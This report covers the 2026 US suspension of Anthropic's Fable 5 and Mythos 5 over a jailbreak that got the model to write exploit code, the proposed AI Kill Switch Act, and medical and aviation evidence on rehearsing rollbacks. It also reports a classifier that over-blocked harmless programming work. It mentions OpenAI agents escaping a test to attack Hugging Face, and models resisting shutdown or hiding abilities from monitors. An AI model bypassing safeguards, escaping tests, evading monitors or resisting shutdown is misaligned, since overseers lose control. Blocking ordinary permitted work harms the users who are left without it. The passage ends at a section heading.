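The US government forced Anthropic to take both versions of a new model offline three days after their release on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards). It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on June 11.

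The next day, at President Trump's direction, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to expect a letter (Axios, *How the world's top AI models were revived*). The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time and gave no details of the national security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model (*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

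The letter imposed an export control, a legal restriction on who may receive a sensitive technology. It barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night to say the order would take the models offline, and that Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

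An export control was a poor match for the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, any American could have kept using the jailbreak, while some of the engineers who might have fixed it would have lost access to the model. The control probably appealed to officials because it was available immediately and required no public finding about the model's safety. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

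### What each side said

David Sacks, an adviser to the president, gave the government's version in a post the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. The government then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Officials also told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate.

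They were also worried about China. The White House said that Anthropic had earlier given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and officials had threatened export controls over it. People close to the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Semafor, which reported the suspicion, could not establish its basis. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. A source close to the company said that it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without needing a threat.

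Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak and that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. It argued that no lab can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so requiring withdrawal for a narrow one would stop almost every new release in the industry. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

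The two accounts are partly compatible. Amodei evidently spoke to officials several times before the letter came, and he argued that the jailbreak was minor. Officials may have heard this as a refusal, while Anthropic thought it was still discussing a technical question. The accounts conflict over whether anyone had warned the company of a national security threat before the deadline, and no published record settles that.

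The later evidence on the danger mostly favours Anthropic. The company tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration attack. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins that many security experts who had seen the report agreed that other models could do the same and thought the government had overreacted. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not give the results.

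This looks like a false stop, though Anthropic supplied much of the evidence and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. Officials who knew less on June 12 could still have been right to order a short pause. If a jailbreak had unlocked all of Mythos's capabilities, attackers anywhere could have used them, and even a small chance of that would justify a few days of testing. It is harder to justify an order that gave no reasons, or one that also took Mythos from partners Anthropic had already vetted.

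### Eighteen days without the models

Anthropic said it had deployed the withdrawn model to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models stayed available, so most customers had a fallback, but security teams had fewer good substitutes. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Companies were using it to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers did, and Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the order left them less time to do so.

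On June 14 more than 100 technology and security executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban. They argued that the ban had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". The signatories came from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Google, some of which presumably wanted the models back for their own use. But they had a point about the balance of harm, because a withdrawal takes a security tool from both attackers and defenders, and the vetted users of Mythos were mostly defenders.

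The order also affected people whom the US government does not represent. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. French politicians argued that France should not rely on technology that another government can switch off.

Meanwhile, Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already fixed the problem. They worked with the Commerce Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several White House offices. According to the US official, the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation told the company that the changes were not good enough. The heads of various agencies then approved further changes one by one.

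This was the asymmetric rule on a national scale, since one order had stopped the models but many officials had to agree before the models could return. The officials had no published test for the repair and no deadline for their decision. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the government could have interfered with the sale. The company therefore had reason to accept terms it thought unnecessary.

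On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a list of more than 100 vetted American companies and federal agencies, while the public version, Fable 5, stayed offline. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. The partial restoration shows that a milder response had been possible from the start. Anthropic could perhaps have offered such a list on June 12 if it had already recorded which of its partners met the government's conditions.

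The technical fix was a new classifier, a small model that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that it stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic's older model Opus 4.8 answered those instead. Some users complained within days that Fable performed worse than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

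Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models for testing, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work on a voluntary standard for the industry. It set up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, and began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

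A scale like this could supply the trigger that was missing in June. So far, Anthropic has committed to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to cripple a power grid. None of its commitments limits when the government may order another withdrawal. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

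### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill in Congress on shutting down AI models on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Lieu said the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

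The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) described the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence as having the same power, but the bill's text only requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult them.

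Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The model hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
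- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the weights and records, and warn users as far as it can. The department checks that it has complied. A company that defies an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

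The bill outlines an escalation ladder. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity of a risk. These include slowing a model down, disabling a function, suspending the model, and moving users to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill calls these measures "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used in 2023. The bill's list of required shutdown abilities does not mention halting a training run.

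The bill might not have covered the breach that prompted it. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents began their attack inside a test, using a model the company had not released. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A court might need months to settle this, so Congress would do better to state that an incident counts once a model has escaped from its test.

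The bill would not have authorised the June order against Anthropic either. Researchers had shown that users could get round Fable's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden from a monitor or caused any deaths. The Secretary's power begins only after an incident, so it does not cover a danger that someone discovers beforehand. However, the bill leaves in place the export powers the government used in June, and officials could use those again whenever the new law did not apply.

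At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, when he joins his party's leadership in the House. If it does not pass by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### For and against an outside authority

The main reason to let an outsider stop a model is that a lab has a large financial stake when it judges its own work. Amodei seems to have been right that Amazon's jailbreak was minor, but a chief executive with a dangerous model would have the same incentive to call the problem minor. A government can also compare reports from several labs, and it can restrain all of them at once so that none falls behind the others by stopping. The June order lacked this last advantage because it applied to only one company.

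Labs may also fail to notice their own emergencies. Hugging Face's staff detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic itself supports outside authority in principle, and argued in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

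The June order had none of those qualities, which makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The White House says this dispute had nothing to do with the order. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Some of the officials' complaints were about the company's manner. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic could not make its models jailbreak-proof, the solution might be a change of attitude.

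Neil Chilson, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that companies will spend their time competing for political favour if officials can withdraw a product without a fixed standard. The threat of a sudden ban could also reduce safety. Governments learn about most faults from the labs and their partners, and a lab that expects a ban may look less hard for faults or keep quiet about them. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government thought the June order put this voluntary cooperation at risk. Disclosure laws can help, but they cannot make a company look for faults.

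Denying the government any power to order a stop would not remove the political risk, because officials have already used a law meant for exports to shut down a model. A specific law would at least require them to name an incident and report it to Congress. The secrecy also extends to reviews of new models before release. According to *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), a White House official said in August that agencies had finished a framework for these reviews, but its wording had not been made public.

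The Kill Switch Act would still leave room for abuse. Almost any odd behaviour by an agent could count as pursuing an unintended goal, so an official who disliked a company could probably find an incident to justify an order. The company's first appeal goes to the same Secretary who gave the order, and the order has no end date.

The asymmetric rule makes stopping easy because people inside a lab are under pressure to carry on. A government official faces nearly the opposite pressure, because they may be blamed for a disaster but lose little if a harmless model stays offline for a month. A simple remedy would be to let one official stop a model for only a few days unless an independent panel or a court reviews the evidence and renews the order.

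## Rehearsing a rollback or shutdown

A duty officer with authority to order a rollback may never have ordered one, and the engineers who would carry it out may never have loaded the old version. Anaesthetists may likewise never have performed an emergency front-of-neck airway on a patient, so they practise it on manikins.

Practice can improve how well people carry out a procedure, how soon they decide to start it, and how clearly they communicate. A team can have one of these abilities and lack the others. For example, one of Elaine Bromiley's doctors was a surgeon who could have opened her windpipe, but nobody decided that he should.

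### Practising the procedure

The usual front-of-neck airway is a cricothyroidotomy. In *What is the minimum training required for successful cricothyroidotomy?*, Wong and colleagues (2003) showed 102 anaesthetists a video and had each of them perform ten cricothyroidotomies in a row on a manikin. An attempt succeeded if air reached the lungs within 40 seconds of the anaesthetist first feeling the neck. The anaesthetists stopped getting faster after about four attempts, and 96% succeeded on the fifth. Wong and colleagues recommended at least five practice attempts but did not know how soon people need to practise again.

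Loke, Rogers and Salzman (2026), in *Simulation‐Based Mastery Learning Improves Emergency Medicine Residents' Ability to Perform Emergency Cricothyrotomy*, tested 56 trainee emergency doctors on a 27-step checklist. None got the required 26 steps right at first. All passed after a video and half an hour of coached practice, though 23 needed another half-hour. Five months later, 40 (71%) could still pass. All 56 still put the tube in, but 25 forgot to gather extra intubation supplies and eight did not secure the tube afterwards. Engineers at an AI lab might similarly remember the rollback command but forget to restore the old safety filters.

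Other trainees kept their skill for longer. *Effect of Simulation Training on Compliance with Difficult Airway Management Algorithms* reports that 27 trainee anaesthetists took a median of 117 seconds to do the procedure before a short course. Those retested after 3, 6 and 12 months took 69, 52 and 62 seconds. So few people were retested at each interval that the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. *Training for pediatric cannot intubate cannot oxygenate*, a 2026 review, found that some specialists kept the skill for 12 to 15 months and others began to lose it after three. It suggests yearly refresher training.

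A manikin is also easier to operate on than a real patient. In *Favour the best in case of emergency cricothyroidotomy* (Didion, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2024), 200 anaesthetists, paramedics and medical students each tried three techniques on a manikin, and 599 of the 600 first attempts succeeded. In the British audit of real emergencies, the needle technique failed more often than it worked. A manikin does not bleed and its anatomy is always the same, so practising on one teaches the order of the steps but does not show how often they will work.

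### Practising the decision

Didion and colleagues also timed the decision to start the procedure. They gave 41 of the anaesthetists a simulated patient whose airway had swollen shut after a wasp sting. Those who had already practised the procedure took an average of 180 seconds to decide on it, compared with 233 seconds for those who had not. The difference was only just statistically significant, but if it is real, familiarity with the procedure makes people readier to start it.

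A faster decision is not always a better one. You-Ten and colleagues (2014, *Cricothyrotomy training increases adherence to the ASA difficult airway algorithm*) taught 21 trainee anaesthetists the American guidelines, then had ten of them, chosen at random, practise cricothyrotomy by hand. Two to three weeks later, all 21 faced a simulated "can't intubate, can't oxygenate" emergency. None of the ten made a major departure from the guidelines, but six of the other eleven did, for example by failing to call for help or skipping the laryngeal mask. The practised group called for help sooner than the others (after 26 seconds, compared with 63) but opened the cricothyrotomy kit later (after 130 seconds, compared with 74).

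Part of the delay probably came from trying milder measures that the others had left out, rather than from hesitation. A lab that times its drills should therefore also record what staff did before they ordered a rollback. Most of the people in both studies were still in training, and senior staff with settled habits may change less.

### Practising what people say

Hand practice improved some results in You-Ten and colleagues' trial, but the two groups scored about the same on non-technical skills, which include teamwork and decision-making. Teams probably need separate rehearsals for speaking up.

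British training for "can't intubate, can't oxygenate" (CICO) emergencies covers what to say as well as what to do. *Emergency Front of Neck Access*, a reminder card from Royal United Hospitals Bath, puts declaring the emergency and calling for help ahead of fetching the equipment. In the table-top exercises that accompany the 2025 airway guidelines, a facilitator pauses the case at set points, asks the team what they would do and say, and can rewind to let them try again. A nurse can use the exercise to work out how to tell a consultant that it is time for Plan D, the front of neck procedure, before having to say it in a real emergency. Madden and Dua explain that teams can use printed pictures of the patient and the monitor, so they don't need a simulation centre.

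The same package contains 15-minute workplace sessions, which Madden, Morley and colleagues describe in *DAS AirBites*. The facilitator displays the guidelines, discusses one part of them, demonstrates the equipment and lets everyone try it. Anaesthetists of every grade attend, along with their assistants, recovery staff and operating theatre coordinators.

Many hospitals deliver such sessions from a tea trolley, a practice that began in Bath in 2014. One trainer covers for the anaesthetist in the operating theatre for ten minutes while another teaches the anaesthetist next door, with tea afterwards. The trainers can reach 20 to 30 people in an afternoon, according to BMJ's *Combining the day job with time for training and tea* (2018). Maidstone and Tunbridge Wells NHS Trust has run CICO sessions this way since 2024 and now holds them twice a year, according to its *Anaesthetics rolls out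 smarter training*.

The Bath team collected 710 feedback forms, and 98% of the staff who filled them in felt more confident. This is weak evidence, because people can feel more confident without performing better.

### Short and often

In *Effect of low-dose, high-frequency advanced life support training*, Moll, Riessen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 35 German ambulance staff to either one full day of resuscitation training a year or a two-hour introduction followed by 10 to 15 minutes of training every four weeks. After a year, experts who did not know which training each person had received watched videos of them handling a simulated cardiac arrest and rated each performance from 1 to 5.

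| | Short monthly sessions | One full day |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Teamwork, leadership and other non-technical skills | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Seconds from recognising the arrest to starting compressions | 13 | 18 |
| Seconds from recognising the arrest to starting to check the heart rhythm | 29 | 45 |

The monthly group scored higher on every item, with the largest lead in teamwork, but the two groups were equally confident. The twelve monthly sessions took only two or three hours in total, so even with the introduction these staff spent less time training than the others. However, the monthly group had practised the same scenario that the researchers used for the test, so familiarity may explain part of their lead.

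Research on cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) generally finds that spacing out training sessions helps. *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, a 2026 systematic review, found that people who trained repeatedly kept their skills better than people who trained once, though several of the studies were at moderate to high risk of bias. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR training for children's emergencies, found signs that even two minutes of training a month may help. It also warns that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out.

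### Evidence from real patients

Nearly all of this evidence measures performance only in simulators. *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* (Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of how emergency doctors keep or lose practical skills, and only one reported how performing a procedure changed a patient's treatment.

CICO is too rare for a hospital to measure how many lives training saves. A better test is shoulder dystocia, a childbirth emergency in which the baby's head is out but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pelvic bone. Staff must free the shoulder quickly without damaging the nerves of the arm. *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury and Tears III°/IV°* reports that it occurs in 2% to 3% of births, making it hundreds of times more common than CICO.

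Draycott and colleagues compared births before and after a hospital required all its maternity staff to rehearse for shoulder dystocia, an emergency during birth. Among babies with shoulder dystocia, the rate of nerve injury fell from 9.3% to 2.3%, according to *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*. The study had no control group, so other improvements in care may explain part of the fall.

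A smaller American study, *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026), was less conclusive. Neonatal injuries fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries after training, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.097). The hospital had also started the training because injuries were rising, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one even without training.

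Moll and colleagues also cite a Danish study of 157 real cardiac arrests in hospital. Teams paused chest compressions for less time if their leader had trained in a simulator within the past six months. The leader's years of experience made no measurable difference. The recently trained leaders may have been keener to begin with, but the result is consistent with the trial.

Evidence from medicine supports frequent practice for labs more firmly than it supports any particular interval between rehearsals. It gives good reason to expect that practice will improve performance in the next exercise, and some reason to expect the same in an emergency.

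### Breaking things on purpose

Technology companies can rehearse for failures on their real systems. Google has run planned failure exercises, called Disaster Recovery Testing, since 2006. Staff take services offline or act as though an entire office were unreachable, to see whether their colleagues can keep everything running.

Exercises like this find faults that nobody would notice by reading the plan. The engineer on duty may lack permission to run the recovery command, the emergency contact may have left the company, or the backup may not load. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted its main database by mistake, and staff then learned that their regular backups had been failing unnoticed. They recovered most of the data only because the same engineer had happened to make a copy about six hours earlier.

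A rollback that worked in the spring may fail in the autumn, even if staff remember every step, because engineers have since changed how the system stores conversations. The lab should therefore repeat the exercise after each major release or change to its infrastructure, regardless of when the next one is scheduled.

Automatic stops, like the one that failed at OpenAI in September 2026, also need rehearsing. A lab can test one with little effort by starting a harmless job that tries to reach a forbidden address, then timing how long the job keeps running.

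### What is known about drills at labs

Z.ai, the Chinese lab formerly called Zhipu AI, has made the most specific public claim about emergency drills. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had held at least one full live drill in the previous 12 months. It also reported having a written response plan with trigger thresholds, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. The institute's summary does not describe what Z.ai rehearsed, how long each step took or what went wrong.

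The institute reports no drill at the other seven companies in the same comparison, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That part of its survey concerns plans for controlling AI systems, so those companies may still hold drills. The survey also predates the incidents of 2026. OpenAI tested its research systems with simulated attacks during that summer's pause, but such attacks mainly test the defences, and a lab can pass without anyone having to decide to stop a model.

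Governments may need practice too. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) recommended that the US government hold regular drills for AI emergencies and use the results to revise its plans. A joint drill before the June 2026 order against Anthropic could have settled whom officials should call and what evidence they should bring.

### A model drill

Suppose a lab sells an agent that works on customers' computers. The lab's escalation ladder requires the duty officer to roll the agent back if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An organiser from outside the product team tells the on-call staff that there will be an exercise this month but does not say when. She appoints a colleague who can stop the exercise immediately if a real incident begins.

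At 18:00 on a Saturday, the organiser feeds invented records into the monitoring system. The records seem to show the agent deleting files in three customers' accounts, but in one account the customer's own clean-up software might be responsible. Staff have to decide whether this is an emergency, using the same screens and logs they would have in a real emergency.

In one rehearsal, the vice-president who usually approves rollbacks has agreed not to answer her phone. The ladder lets the duty officer act alone, and the organiser wants to see how long he keeps calling her before he does. Meanwhile, a colleague playing a large customer calls to object. He says his own files are fine and asks the lab to leave his account alone until his product launch on Monday.

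When the duty officer orders the rollback, engineers carry it out for real on 1% of traffic, drawn from customers who agreed to take part. These customers use the old version for an hour. The engineers check that it can read recent conversations, that the old system prompt and safety filters are in place, and that it passes the test the new version supposedly failed. Then they move everyone back to the new version, which tests that switch too.

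The trial has to be large enough to reveal uncommon faults. If the old version fails in one conversation in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, in 3,000 conversations, but 39% in 500. A separate load test is also needed, because a 1% trial can't show whether the lab has enough spare hardware to move everyone to the old version.

The organiser records four times, from which she can work out where the delay lay.

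| Event | Clock time | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The first invented record appears | 18:00 | |
| An engineer declares a possible emergency | 18:14 | 14 minutes to recognise |
| The duty officer orders the rollback | 18:52 | 38 minutes to decide |
| The old version is serving the whole 1% | 19:20 | 28 minutes to take effect |

Here the decision took longest. The duty officer spent 22 of those 38 minutes trying to reach the vice-president, a delay that faster software would not have shortened. In the GPT-4o rollback of April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI lost time at all three stages.

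Some drills should use an alert that staff can prove is harmless within the 30 minutes. Otherwise staff will learn that the right answer is always to stop, and the lab will never find out how often they stop unnecessarily. People who suspect an exercise will still find it easier to order a rollback than they would with real revenue at stake, so they probably decide faster in drills than they would in a real incident.

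The lab can fill the long gaps between quarterly live drills with 15-minute table-top sessions. If 24 people share the on-call duty and four attend each monthly session, everyone takes part twice a year. That may not be often enough, since more than a quarter of Loke and colleagues' trainees had fallen below the standard after five months, but adding sessions takes little time. The facilitator should return to whatever went wrong in the last drill, so in this case the next session would open with the vice-president not answering the phone.

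## Why people hesitate to call a stop, and what lowers the cost

In the invented drill, the ladder let the duty officer order the rollback alone, yet he spent 22 minutes trying to reach the vice-president first. A real officer would have good reasons to do the same. If he rolls the model back, customers complain that evening and everyone knows whose decision it was. Nobody sees a disaster that the rollback prevents, so it will look needless unless engineers later find the fault. If he waits and the agent destroys customers' files, he shares the blame with the people who built, tested and approved the model.

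Suppose an officer loses one unit of standing with his colleagues if he calls a stop that looks needless, and four units if he waits and shares the blame for a disaster. When the danger is real, suppose engineers can prove it after a stop only half the time. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, he expects to lose 1 − 0.5*p* units by stopping and 4*p* units by waiting. Stopping is better for his standing only when *p* is above 1/4.5, or about 22%. A lab that would lose 50 times as much from the disaster as from the stop would be better off if he stopped at 2%.

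If the lab cuts the penalty for a stop that looks needless to a tenth of a unit, his own threshold for calling a stop falls to about 2.5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone who reads the evidence perfectly may still wait too long because of the penalty, in which case teaching him to read the evidence better would not help.

### Escalating commitment

People also find it hard to abandon a plan they chose themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive who splits research money between two divisions of a company. Half chose which division should get the first $10 million, and Staw told the others that a predecessor had chosen. The students then learned whether that division had done well or badly, and split another $20 million.

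Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it about $13.1 million. Students who had inherited the same failure gave the division $9.4 million, and those whose chosen division had succeeded gave it $9.2 million. Psychologists call it escalating commitment when people put more into a failing course of action because they feel responsible for it.

The students were spending imaginary money, and a struggling division may sometimes need more funding. But Staw, Barsade and Koput found a similar pattern in 1997 among 132 Californian banks, which they followed for nine years. Banks were more willing to admit that loans were bad, and to write them off, after senior managers had left. New managers may instead like to clear out losses while they can still blame a predecessor. Either way, the manager who approved a model's release is a poor choice to decide whether to withdraw it.

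In 1992, Simonson and Staw used imaginary business decisions to test ways of getting people to put less money into a failing product. People invested less if they had set a minimum target for the product beforehand, or if they expected to be judged on how they decided rather than on the result. A minimum target works like a trigger in an escalation ladder. The finding about judgment suggests that a lab should judge people who call a stop by what they knew at the time.

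### Speaking up to senior colleagues

The person who sees the need for a stop often has to persuade someone more senior. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees from several industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. The fear they mentioned most was that others would think badly of them.

Two hospital experiments suggest that nurses are more likely to refuse a dangerous order when they know the drug and can talk to colleagues. In 1966 Hofling and colleagues had an unknown "doctor" telephone 22 nurses and tell each to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. All but one set out to do it before an observer stopped them. Rank and Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew well, and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 prepared to give the overdose.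 An engineer on call at night may likewise find it easier to object after talking to someone outside the product team.

Training people to be braver has a weaker record. In a study by Raemer, Kolbe and colleagues (2016), 71 practising anaesthetists took part in a simulated operation, and some, chosen at random, first attended a workshop on speaking up. Those who attended challenged their colleagues no more than the others did. Asked what had held them back, the anaesthetists mentioned doubt about whether they were right, respect for the other person's experience and expected repercussions, all of which a short workshop could do little to change.

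### How medicine makes the call easier

One remedy for hesitation is to divide a frightening decision into smaller ones. In the Vortex approach, developed by the Australian anaesthetist Nicholas Chrimes, the team makes its best effort at each of three ways to deliver oxygen: a face mask, a supraglottic airway and a breathing tube. The team can try them in any order, up to three times each. When the best effort at one has failed, someone fetches the kit for a front-of-neck airway. After two have failed, someone opens the kit. After all three have failed, a doctor cuts into the neck to create the airway, even if the patient's oxygen saturation has not yet fallen.

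A doctor who announces that the best effort with the breathing tube has failed is reporting a completed step, which is much easier than admitting defeat. By the time the team has to declare a "can't intubate, can't oxygenate" emergency, everyone has already heard two such reports and the emergency airway kit is open. The approach makes sense, but it is supported mainly by clinicians' reasoning and simulations.

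The evidence for preparing the neck in advance is better. In a randomised trial on cadavers whose necks were hard to feel, Siddiqui and colleagues (2015) found that trainees who located the membrane with ultrasound did less damage to the larynx and windpipe but took much longer. A doctor who finds and marks the membrane before giving the anaesthetic gets the benefit without the delay.

Scripted phrases help people who know what they want to say but not how to say it. The Difficult Airway Society recommends CUSS, an acronym for four increasingly forceful warnings: "I'm concerned", "I'm uncomfortable", "this is a safety issue" and "stop". A nurse in Elaine Bromiley's operating theatre could have said "this is a safety issue" instead of announcing that the tracheostomy set was available.

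The Society also wants anaesthetists to expect prompts from their assistants, and it suggests call-out checklists. If the assistant's job includes announcing "that was the third attempt", the assistant can say it without challenging anyone, and would be making a mistake by staying silent. The Society gives no trial evidence for these measures, and the result of Raemer and colleagues' workshop is a reason to doubt that such phrases work unless senior staff have agreed to respond to them.

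The last remedy is to review decisions without blame, as Harmer did after Bromiley's death. The clearest evidence that this changes behaviour comes from air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required controllers to report safety incidents but kept the reports confidential and protected the people who made them from punishment. The Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. Because the law also made reporting compulsory, the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone, and more reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

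### Go-arounds in aviation

Calling off a launch closely resembles a go-around, in which pilots abandon a landing, climb away and try again. A crew should go around if the aircraft is too fast, too high or not properly set up as it nears the runway. Airlines typically require the approach to be stable by 1,000 feet above the airport, or 500 feet in good visibility. Many have a no-fault policy, under which they will not punish a pilot for going around or demand a justification.

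Pilots still rarely go around (break off the landing and climb away) when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit that studies aviation accidents, estimated that 3% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to land in about 97% of those cases. It also judged that a go-around could have prevented 83% of the cases it examined in which an aircraft ran off the runway.

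Almost all of the 3,400 land safely, so each one gives the crew another reason to think the rule is too strict. The Foundation's survey found that pilots who continued saw less risk in doing so. A no-fault policy removes the punishment for stopping, but it doesn't change the belief that stopping is unnecessary. The Foundation therefore recommended criteria that pilots would find more realistic and a lower height for the compulsory decision.

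The Foundation estimates that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, partly because crews seldom practise the manoeuvre. Hesitating to go around is therefore not always irrational.

### What labs could copy

A lab could use stages like those in the Vortex approach, so that a rollback is nearly finished by the time anyone has to order it.

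| Stage | Airway team | AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| One effort has failed | Fetch the kit | Load the old version on spare machines and test it |
| Two have failed | Open the kit | Move a small share of traffic to it and draft the notice to customers |
| The trigger is met | Cut | Move everyone to the old version |

An engineer can start the first stage because of a vague doubt, without accusing anyone of having released a bad model. The preparation in this stage takes some hardware and perhaps an hour of work, which the lab should treat as an ordinary expense. The person keeping the incident log can announce each stage ("two fixes have failed, so we are moving to stage two") so that a junior engineer doesn't have to propose it.

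OpenAI's 30-minute rule also lowers the personal cost of pausing, because the person who pauses a job is only doing what the company expects.

The lab should give staff credit for stops they call in good faith that turn out to be needless. Someone outside the product team can review each stop using only the information the caller had at the time. If the decision was reasonable, the reviewer records that in the caller's favour, whatever the engineers found later. Managers can also thank these callers publicly, because staff will learn more from how the lab treats one colleague than from its written policy.

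Pay is harder to fix, since many employees own shares whose value may depend on the next release. But the lab can at least exclude the duty officer from any bonus tied to launch dates and have someone outside the product team set the officer's salary. Banking has a precedent. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, adopted the principle that banks should pay risk-control staff independently of the businesses those staff oversee.

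Routinely publishing a list of stops would make each one less dramatic. A lab could do this quarterly, giving the reason for each stop, how long it lasted and whether the danger was real. Readers would need to interpret the count carefully, because a lab that lists no stops may be hiding them or missing problems that warrant them. In a 1996 study of hospital nursing units, Amy Edmondson found that units with better leadership had higher recorded rates of drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them.

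### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

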